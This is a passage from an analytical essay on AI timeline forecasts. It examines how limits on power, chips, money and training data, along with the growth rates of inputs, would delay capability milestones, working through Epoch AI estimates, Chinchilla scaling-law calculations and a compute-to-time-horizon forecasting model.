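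That conclusion applies to one machine on one campus. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected a similar power requirement of about 10 GW for the largest training run, but expected developers to spread the run over several sites. This difference helps explain why *AI in 2030* emphasizes investment more than power, while the other paper puts power first.

Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance the largest training runs required. Experiments and customers use much of that capacity, but a developer could divert some of it to training. If a developer could use the full tenfold margin, training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for about 20 months after the machines stopped growing.

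By contrast, the limits on power, chips and money will all arrive sooner once training runs stop getting longer, because machines will then have to grow faster to keep training compute on trend. The largest runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and at that rate would last 16 months in 2030. Developers have good reason to stop lengthening runs well before that point, because a rival who starts later has better chips and algorithms.

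### The forecasts against the data for 2026

The largest known AI data centre in 2026 is the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI. It is larger than Pilz and colleagues' trend implied for that year.

| | Projected for June 2026 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 1.1 GW |
| Cost | $14 billion, hardware only | $35 billion, all capital costs |

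Buildings cost about $10 billion per gigawatt, which would raise the projected total to $20 billion. New Carlisle exceeds the projection by 40% on computing power and by at least 75% on electrical power and cost. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the earlier trend. The 2024 forecast gave a range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus in 2030, and the industry has already passed the low end.

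The compute used in training runs is roughly following the trend of fourfold growth a year, which passes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers don't always disclose their training compute, so a larger run may exist.

Chip supply also looks close to the 2024 forecast's median. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If the stock keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, the rate given in *AI in 2030*, it will reach about 420 million by the start of 2030. The forecast's central assumption was that one training run could use 26% of the total. That share would be about 110 million, compared with the forecast's median of 100 million.

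The growth rate may not hold. Chipmakers' quarterly sales of new computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these signs are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

The stock of AI chips in January 2026 needed at least 10 GW of power. If computing power grew 28-fold by 2030 and energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for the leading machines, the stock would need about 87 GW. Epoch AI's work on the power demands of frontier training assumed that the US would keep half of the world's AI capacity. On that assumption, US chips would need about 43 GW, more than the 30 GW that the 2024 forecast had available for AI in the US.

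Power is therefore still a tighter limit than chips, but not by much. The shortfall would leave about 30% of the US chips without electricity. That would reduce usable compute by 0.16 orders of magnitude, or about two months' growth if compute grows tenfold a year. A small change in how fast utilities expand would eliminate the shortfall or double it.

Money looks tighter in 2026 than it did in 2024. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five companies' combined capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

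Spending by AI developers shows no sign yet of the slowdown that longer lead times should cause. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and the growth of that spending at fourfold a year. But developers rent much of their compute from companies that began building years earlier, so a slowdown in construction would affect developers' spending only later.

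### A higher price and a missing connection

A power shortage that only raises the price of electricity has little effect on the forecast date. Suppose electricity is 10% of the cost of compute and its price doubles. Compute then costs 10% more, so a fixed budget buys 9% less of it. This loss of 0.04 orders of magnitude delays the date by about two weeks if effective compute is growing by one order of magnitude a year. Electricity would have to become eleven times as expensive to halve the compute that the budget buys.

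The 10% is an assumption, but estimates of the real figure are not far from it. According to Epoch AI, an H100 costs about $30,000 and draws 1,700 watts with overheads, and data centres pay about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Running the chip at full power for four years would use about $5,200 of electricity, or 15% of the combined cost of chip and electricity. Including networking equipment and the building would lower electricity's share.

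The cost of power relative to chips is likely to rise, however. Epoch AI estimated that if a developer had to pay to build and operate new gas plants with carbon capture, power for a nine-month run would cost about 20% as much as the chips in 2024 and 40% as much in 2030. The ratio doubles because computing power per dollar was doubling every two years, while computing power per watt was doubling only every three. By 2030, a dollar's worth of chips would provide eight times as much computing power as in 2024 and need twice as much electricity. At 40% of the cost of the chips, power is 29% of the combined cost. Doubling the price of power would then cut the compute that a fixed budget buys by 22% and set progress back by about six weeks.

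A missing grid connection causes a much larger loss. If a developer has power for only half of its chips, the other half sit idle, and the loss is 0.3 orders of magnitude, or nearly four months. A modeller who represents a power shortage as a higher electricity price will therefore find that power hardly affects the date, even if the real problem is a lack of grid connections.

### Ways round a power limit

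A developer can generate its own power. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that a gas or solar plant takes under two years to build. Connecting a new power plant to the US grid took five years on average, and building a transmission line took about ten. Even if on-site power costs 40% as much as the chips, a fixed budget buys only 29% less compute than if power were free, a loss of less than two months' progress. Construction time matters more than this cost, unless the developer starts building before it needs the power.

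The largest sites are harder to supply this way. Power stations above 3 GW have taken around five years to build in the US, and gas plants need pipelines, which may also be delayed. In 2024 two utilities were disputing Amazon's bid to take 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

Spreading a training run over several sites lets it draw power from more than one regional grid. Judging by the middles of the two power ranges in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, this raises the ceiling almost fourfold, equal to about 11 months' growth in training compute. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres.

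The sites have to exchange updates after every batch. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop joining the main US data-centre hubs, signals would take about 0.11 seconds for each exchange. A 300-day run would therefore have time for 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The links' bandwidth is a tighter limit, but Epoch AI expected it to allow runs of between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030. More fibre would raise that limit at modest cost compared with the chips.

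Training for longer also raises the limit on training compute, but it does little to bring the forecast date forward. In 2030, a 5 GW campus could complete about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days and about 2 × 10²⁹ in 300 days. Tripling the compute adds 0.48 orders of magnitude, which equals 25 weeks of progress at one order of magnitude a year, but the longer run takes an extra 200 days, or more than 28 weeks.

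### What would show that a limit binds today

People in the industry often call power, memory or money the bottleneck. Complementary slackness, the principle that a resource with some left unused isn't the limit, suggests testing these claims by looking for what is idle. If power is the limit, finished chips sit idle for lack of electricity, and new power is used as soon as it is available. If chips are the limit, data centres with power have empty racks. If money is the limit, a developer has a site, a power supply and an offer of chips but can't finance the project.

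Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. This suggests that supply, rather than weak demand, limits the pace of growth. The estimate doesn't show which input is scarce, because a shortage of power, chips or money would look the same to customers.

Long queues for grid connections are weak evidence that power limits compute growth. Epoch AI noted in its 2024 forecast that power projects waiting to join the US grid had a combined capacity of 1,480 GW, more than the 1,200 GW of all existing US plants. But most such projects eventually withdraw. If a state stopped connecting new data centres, the country's maximum compute would fall only if developers could neither build in other states nor generate their own power. The global maximum would fall only if they also couldn't build abroad.

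A memory shortage is harder to escape by moving, because a few companies supply the whole world. But buyers of AI chips can outbid other users of memory. Production of high-bandwidth memory was set to double or triple between 2023 and 2024, largely because manufacturers switched capacity from ordinary memory chips. A shortage could therefore last until 2030 and mostly affect makers of phones and personal computers. Showing that memory limits AI would require evidence that AI chip output rises and falls with memory supply and that AI companies can't get more memory by paying more.

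Recent shipments don't suggest a hard stop. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI, and the shipped chips' combined computing power doubled. Memory supply could still have kept shipments below what Google wanted, since the supply of a limiting input can itself grow quickly.

A shortage of new chips would also take time to affect the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that a leading run used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while under way. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Developers could keep training runs growing for some years by taking a larger share of a slowly growing total, if they could afford to outbid other users.

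Companies' investment plans are a poor guide to how much compute they will get. If memory prices rise, for example, companies will spend more for the same number of chips. If companies raised their budgets but got no more chips because something else was already holding them back, that would be stronger evidence that money isn't the limit.

The limit that stops growth first can be easier to remove than the others. Epoch AI judged power to be more flexible than chip production, the other of the two tightest limits, because the electricity industry is less concentrated than chipmaking and could probably add 100 GW with three to five years' notice. New chip factories need large investments and highly specialised workers. A forecast for 2035 that holds power at its 2030 ceiling but lets chip production grow freely may therefore be wrong about which limit stops growth first.

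## How does a shortage of data enter a forecast?

A data shortage lowers the effective compute that a forecast's compute curve provides, because each extra FLOP improves the model less. Unlike a power shortage, it leaves the curve itself unchanged. To estimate the delay, a modeller has to convert the missing text into missing orders of magnitude of effective compute, which can be done with a scaling law.

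### The loss formula

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, equal to about 0.8 English words on average. The model's average prediction error is called its loss, L. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss to over 400 training runs. It became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained according to their results:

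L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error due to limited text. Researchers estimate A, B, a and b from training runs, and a and b determine how quickly each error shrinks as N and D grow.

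*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives the compute needed for training as about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore train on less text. As the budget grows, the best split increases both at nearly the same rate. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers need about twice as much text every year.

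Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from 240 of the original runs and found that the published values fitted those runs badly. One of the original study's lead authors later explained that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. They imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the original constants.

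### A hundred times the compute on the same text

Suppose a developer has one trillion tokens and can't get more. With the corrected constants, that is the optimal amount of text for a model with 54 billion parameters, which takes 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The model's limited size adds 0.089 to the loss and the limited text adds 0.085, which brings the loss to 1.992.

The developer then gets 100 times as much compute and uses all of it to train a larger model, with 5.4 trillion parameters. The error from limited model size falls to 0.018, but the error from limited text stays at 0.085, and the loss is 1.920. With unlimited text, the developer could have reached the same loss by training a model with 240 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens. That takes 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 19 times the original compute. The data cap therefore reduced the gain in effective compute by 0.72 orders of magnitude,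 from 2 to 1.28.

| Compute, as a multiple of the original | Equivalent multiple with unlimited text | Orders gained | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 19 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 1.65 | 2.35 |
| Unlimited | 56 | 1.75 | – |

The cap on text has little effect at first, but successive tenfold increases in compute add 0.81, 0.47 and 0.25 orders of magnitude. The total gain never exceeds 1.75 orders, or about 56-fold. These gains are the same for any starting amount of text, as long as the model begins at its optimal size. The original Chinchilla constants give similar results, with a hundredfold increase in compute yielding an 18-fold gain instead of about 19-fold, and a ceiling of 51-fold.

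The formula is less reliable here because the 5.4-trillion-parameter model has only 0.19 tokens per parameter, far fewer than in ordinary training. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 because the formula fitted them badly, and some large models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The equivalent of a hundredfold increase may therefore be less than 19. The formula's constants also depend on the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports exponents of 0.471 and 0.874 for Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written textbooks and stories. Those exponents would lower the ceiling from 56 to 31.

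### From lost orders to a later date

In the invented forecast, software adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and compute adds 0.6. Suppose power and chips are plentiful, but text runs out in January 2030 with 2 orders of magnitude still to go.

If software still adds 0.4 orders a year, growth averages 0.84 orders a year over the last 2 orders, which take 2.38 years instead of 2. The delay formula gives 2 × (1/0.84 − 1/1.0) = 0.38 years, or about four and a half months. If 4 orders remained in 2030, average growth would fall to 0.67 orders a year and the delay would be two years.

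This calculation assumes that a shortage of text doesn't reduce the benefit of better algorithms. Some algorithms get more out of each token, but others only reduce the compute that training needs. If all software progress only reduced the compute needed, it would act like extra compute and face the same limit. Total progress after January 2030 could then never exceed 1.75 orders of magnitude, and a milestone 2 orders away would never arrive. If the amount a model learns from each token instead doubled every year, developers could make full use of the growing compute and there would be no delay. The date therefore depends more on how much of software progress comes from using data better than on the exact size of the text supply.

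### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that models would use them all by 2024. In their 2024 revision, they instead used the size of Google's index and the average amount of text on a page to estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They also assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text without much loss of performance, and that training on it repeatedly would be equivalent to having three to five times as much text.

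These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and the median date for using it all moved to 2028. Most of the increase since the 2022 estimate came from findings that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and papers, and that models can train on the same text several times.

A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text becomes about a hundredfold error in compute, because a larger supply of text also justifies a larger model. The 90% interval for the stock therefore covers two orders of magnitude of compute, or more than three years of growth at fourfold a year.

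Developers can also use up the text sooner by overtraining, or training a smaller model on more text than is optimal to make it cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock a year earlier, with training runs of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁸.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave a similar range for the stock, 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and found that training datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year. It concluded that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole would not. The largest training runs would pass 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2029 on the fourfold trend. That is a quarter of the central estimate of the compute that power would allow in 2030, so in a forecast that counted only text, training runs would reach the data limit before the power limit.

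Epoch AI's 2024 forecast ranked power as the tightest constraint partly because it counted images, video and audio as data, along with text. It assumed that an image or a second of video was worth 22 tokens, which would add about 400 trillion tokens to the supply. Its estimate of effective data in 2030 ranged from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Images and video ease the data limit only if training on them improves the abilities the milestone requires, and there is little research on how well such learning transfers. For a milestone defined by coding, video may help much less than its token count implies.

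### Repeating the same text

Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, which *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises, found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text. Further repetition brought meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40. Their scaling law makes each repetition worth less than the one before. If a model sees U unique tokens once and then repeats them r times, the effective amount of data is

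U × [1 + K × (1 − e^(−r/K))]

where K is a constant that determines how quickly the value of repetition fades. With K = 14, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of new text, sixteen are worth 10 and forty are worth 14. However many passes follow, the total can't exceed 15.

Training on the same data more than once raises the cap but doesn't remove it. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens by Villalobos and colleagues already includes a three- to fivefold gain from this repetition, so a modeller who starts from that figure and adds the gain again would count it twice.

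Even a gradual approach to a ceiling may be optimistic. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that too many repetitions of 200 million tokens made a 300-million-parameter model worse, because it overfitted, learning its training text too closely to predict new text well. In the formula above, extra repetition never does harm, but Muennighoff and colleagues had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting it. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. Even with tuned training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

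If this also happens at the scale of the largest training runs, enlarging the model on fixed text will stop helping before the 56-fold ceiling. But the experiments were far smaller, and developers can also use compute to prevent overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists changes to regularisation, the techniques that discourage overfitting, as an alternative to more passes or a larger model.

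### Generated text and practice tasks

Using AI-generated text removes the limit on the quantity of training data but requires more compute. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast considered a developer who uses an existing model to write the training text for a new model trained with ten times as much compute. The existing model can match the quality of a model trained with that much compute if it reasons step by step, but it then needs ten times as much compute to produce the same amount of text.

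Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and generating text takes about 2. The old model has about a third as many parameters as the new one. Generating the text therefore takes about 2 × 10 × 0.32 = 6.4 FLOP per token for each parameter of the new model, roughly as much as training on it. Synthetic data would double the compute needed, a loss of 0.3 orders of magnitude. In the invented forecast, this delays the milestone by less than four months, even if many orders of magnitude remain. The data cap causes a longer delay, which grows with the number of orders remaining.

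Epoch AI called this estimate very speculative and noted that nobody had yet shown the technique working at scale in the main training of a leading model. In 2025 it reported a widespread belief that the newest models rely heavily on synthetic data. The method works best where software can check the output, as in mathematics and programming. Where checking is unreliable, using more compute to generate text may stop improving it. Repeated training on AI output can also make a model's own output more uniform and less realistic, a problem called model collapse.

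Reinforcement learning needs much less human text. A model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-generated problems and produced trillions of tokens of training data. The limits then become the supply of tasks with checkable answers and the compute needed to attempt them, run the environments and sometimes have another model judge the results.

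Better environments may not make up for a shortage of text. Epoch AI points to early evidence that reasoning training may not take a model far beyond what it learned from its original data. A shortage of environments is also hard to put into a forecast. The Chinchilla law describes how well a model predicts text and has no term for practice tasks, so a modeller can't use it to convert that shortage into orders of magnitude of effective compute.

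### Models that leave data out

A timeline model can use the Chinchilla law and still have no data limit. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses the law to estimate how much effective compute transformative AI requires, but doesn't account for whether there would be enough text to train it. A modeller who wants to test the effect of a data limit in such a model has to add one first.

In the original AI Futures Model, data keeps pace with algorithms, as it does in the version of the invented forecast with no delay. This assumption is most doubtful in simulations where AI greatly speeds up research. If automated researchers improve algorithms five times as fast, the model implies that data improves five times as fast too. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text on the web to grow by no more than 10% a year, so synthetic data and practice tasks would have to supply nearly all of the improvement.

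Lifland, one of the model's developers, adjusted for data outside the model. With his inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his own forecast was mid-2032. He attributed the extra year and a half mainly to unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks, without giving a figure for either. His previous model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen the forecast "a bit", at least where synthetic data was hard to rely on.

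The adjustment shows which way Lifland thought the model was wrong and roughly by how much overall. It doesn't show what his median would be if data were plentiful, because data might account for three months of the adjustment or for twelve. If a developer proved that synthetic data worked in every field, a reader would have reason to move Lifland's date earlier but wouldn't know how far.

His 90th percentile moved from 2062 to 2085. A data cap could explain this, because it would delay the latest dates most, but so could less trust in the model, which would also widen the range.

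Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers, moved his dates back by one year. He considered poor data efficiency a plausible weakness of current AI, but thought that learning from many deployed copies might compensate for it. The difference of about six months between the two adjustments can't be attributed to data alone, because the two men also disagreed about the model's other weaknesses.

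In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their reasons included newly tested models and a shorter estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons. The faster growth suggests that a shortage of data wasn't severely slowing progress at the time, but it can't show what will happen when text runs out.

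Lifland could make his allowance for data testable by stating the chance that synthetic data falls short and the delay he expects if it does. For example, a 30% chance of a three-year delay would make the average date 11 months later. He could then add that delay to a random 30% of the model's simulations to measure how far the median moves, separately from any allowance for unknown errors.

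## What can be learned by comparing the growth rates of inputs?

Arguments about bottlenecks often start from a chart that plots compute, spending, electricity and AI capability against time. The vertical axis is usually logarithmic, so a straight line means steady percentage growth, and its slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Training compute that grows fourfold a year, for example, has a slope of 0.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a slope of about 0.52.

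Readers can compare the slopes of quantities measured in different units, but not their heights. Unless both are converted to the same unit, whether a line for gigawatts runs above or below a line for FLOP, and where the two cross, depends on how someone drew the axes. People also infer too much from the slopes. The fastest-growing input may contribute very little to progress, the slowest-growing may be far from running short, and two inputs that grow at the same rate may have no causal connection.

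### What an input contributes

An input's contribution to growth is its elasticity multiplied by its growth rate. The elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. Economists call this calculation growth accounting. For AI research, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

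(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Suppose a developer triples its experiment compute every year and expands its research staff 1.6-fold. Compute grows by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and, with an elasticity of 0.45, adds 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.21 orders of magnitude to the pace of progress. Staff grows by 0.20 orders of magnitude and, with an elasticity of 0.55, adds 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11. The pace of progress therefore roughly doubles each year, and about two-thirds of the increase comes from compute, even though staff has the higher elasticity.

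Now suppose the developer's data storage grows tenfold a year but has an elasticity of only 0.02. Storage would have the steepest line on the chart, yet it would contribute 0.02 orders of magnitude a year, a tenth as much as compute. Readers couldn't learn this from the chart because it shows growth rates but not elasticities. Elasticities have to come from experiments or from comparisons in which only one input changes.

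Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If capacity to run agents is proportional to computing capacity (an elasticity of 1), compute accounts for 0.41 of the 0.66 orders of magnitude of growth. The other 0.25, a factor of about 1.8, came from something else, such as chips or software better suited to the work. Economists call this remainder the residual and often attribute it to technology, but it also includes any error in the assumed elasticity.

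### Dating a shortage

A slow-growing input with spare capacity isn't yet a bottleneck, and it may be growing slowly only because customers have had no use for more. When it will run short depends on its headroom, which is current supply divided by current demand, and on the growth rates of both. If demand grows by a factor d each year, supply by a factor s, and the headroom is H, the two cross after

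log H / (log d − log s) years.

If demand for an input doubles each year, while supply grows by a factor of 1.2 a year and starts at eight times demand, the input would run short in 0.903 / (0.301 − 0.079), or about 4.1 years, using base-10 logarithms. With the same growth in demand, a second input whose supply grows by a factor of 1.6 a year but starts at only 1.5 times demand would run short in 1.8 years. The input with the faster-growing supply would therefore become the bottleneck more than two years earlier.

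The date is sensitive to all three numbers. If the headroom is fourfold, the shortage arrives 1.4 years earlier. If suppliers respond to rising demand by expanding supply 1.4-fold each year, the shortage arrives after 5.8 years.

The same formula can estimate when leading AI developers will no longer be able to grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so their headroom was a factor of 3.3 to 5. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the three companies' combined compute grows fourfold a year and the world's total grows 2.5-fold, they will need all of the world's AI compute between early and late 2028. Other buyers won't give up all their chips, so the three would have to slow down sooner. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as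 the world total, which would be 2.5-fold a year unless chipmakers sped up.

### From parallel lines to a causal model

If two start-ups in unrelated industries both triple their sales every year, their sales will form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, even though neither company's growth causes the other's. A causal connection between compute and the time horizon is more plausible, but parallel lines alone aren't enough to establish it. That also requires a proposed mechanism and evidence that would have come out differently if the mechanism were wrong.

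*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker published in November 2025, supplies a mechanism. It is the source of the rule that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. They begin with an equation for the time horizon, Y:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. A further equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

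dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate of improvement, and E is the compute developers spend on experiments. The constant λ determines how much additional experiments help, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

Experiment compute is the only research input in this equation, which leaves out both human and AI researchers, so better AI can't speed up research. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. They chose it because compute could plausibly be what limits research and because it simplifies the mathematics. They claim accuracy only for the period before any such feedback takes hold.

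Let g with a subscript stand for the growth rate of each quantity. Differentiating the logarithm of the first equation gives

g_Y = e × (g_C + g_A)

where e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. This is growth accounting with training compute and algorithms as the inputs, and both have the same elasticity because they multiply each other inside F.

Dividing the research equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiment compute grows steadily, that ratio tends towards a constant. If algorithms improve faster than the constant rate, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows, and if they improve more slowly, progress picks up. The two forces balance when β × g_A = λ × g_E, which means

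g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

At recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap from this balance closes within months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition.

They also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, so both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting this into the equation for the time horizon gives

g_Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × g

Nothing so far prevents e from changing as models get larger. But if the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, e must have been constant, which is true only if F is a power law. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the power law will continue to hold. The multiplier e × (1 + λ/β) is then fixed, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They estimate the multiplier by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, then apply it to projected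 compute growth to forecast horizon growth.

Their lines for OpenAI's compute and time horizon have nearly the same slope, but they note that the theory would work equally well if the horizon had grown half as fast as compute, with a multiplier of 0.5. Their separate estimates of the constants suggest why the slopes are close. They put e at 0.454, which means that compute alone has a less than proportional effect on the horizon. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which means that algorithmic progress nearly doubles that effect, giving a multiplier of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89.

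### A test within two families of models

If the power law is right, models trained with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute. Families trained with different algorithms should form lines at different heights with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes.

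They measured the Llama models' horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. They then fitted lines with a shared slope to the data, letting the line's height differ for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for these differences in height (R² = 0.906). The data covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

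The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the largest model had far less text per parameter than the smallest. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the minimum compute needed to reach each model's loss with the best split between parameters and text. Replacing actual compute with this figure raised the R squared to 0.949.

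The fit supports a constant elasticity within the range tested, but two families provide limited evidence, and the 30 points come from fewer than 30 models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. The fit also tests only part of the argument. It holds algorithms fixed to measure e, so it can't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly if compute growth slowed.

The effect of slower compute growth depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress would slow with it, which has not been tested. The framework implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about twofold to 37-fold. If they kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute growth, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would slow the time horizon's growth by 26%, instead of the 50% that the proportional rule predicts. The Llama and Qwen data fit both predictions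 equally well.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, leaving out the compute used to serve customers. To convert spending into FLOP, they had to make some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. For later years, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at the past rate. Projected compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

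At 50% reliability, a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. This four-year delay is shorter than the seven-year delay at 80% reliability. AI reaches any given horizon at 50% reliability first, so more of the progress toward it happens while compute is still growing quickly.

The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data could make the delays longer. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which e falls as compute rises, and it explained 97.2% of the variation. With that curve, their forecast has the slowdown delaying a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Diminishing returns raise the compute needed to reach the milestone, so more progress remains to be made when growth slows. They therefore regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and an upper bound if returns increase. Both bounds assume that algorithmic progress depends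 on experiment compute as much as the equations imply.

Their web app lets users enter any path for compute and see the resulting time horizons. Users can run a removal test by entering one path with a power shortage and one without, but the app converts all lost compute growth into lost horizon growth at the same fixed rate.

### Inputs that rose together

Developers have increased compute, research staff and total spending at the same time, often paying for chips and salaries from the same investment. When inputs all rise steadily, history can't show how much each contributed. For example, if compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, staff by 0.2 and the time horizon by 0.5, many pairs of elasticities would fit that history exactly.

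| Elasticity of compute | Elasticity of staff | Past horizon growth | Loss of horizon growth if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

To choose between the rows, a modeller would need data from a period in which compute and staff grew at noticeably different relative rates, or a comparison between companies that combined them differently. More years of the same trends wouldn't help.

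An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds researchers to the equation for algorithms by replacing experiment compute with a combination of labour (weighted 0.67) and compute (0.33). OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues at that pace, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

The change is small for two reasons. Compute still affects the horizon directly through training, and staff has grown much more slowly than compute. AI assistance could weaken the second reason by making effective research labour grow much faster than the number of employees. With compute growing fourfold a year and staff growing 1.6-fold, the appendix's constants imply that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by 43%. If effective labour grew tenfold a year, the reduction would be 28%. This assumes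 that labour can replace compute as easily in the future as the equation allows.

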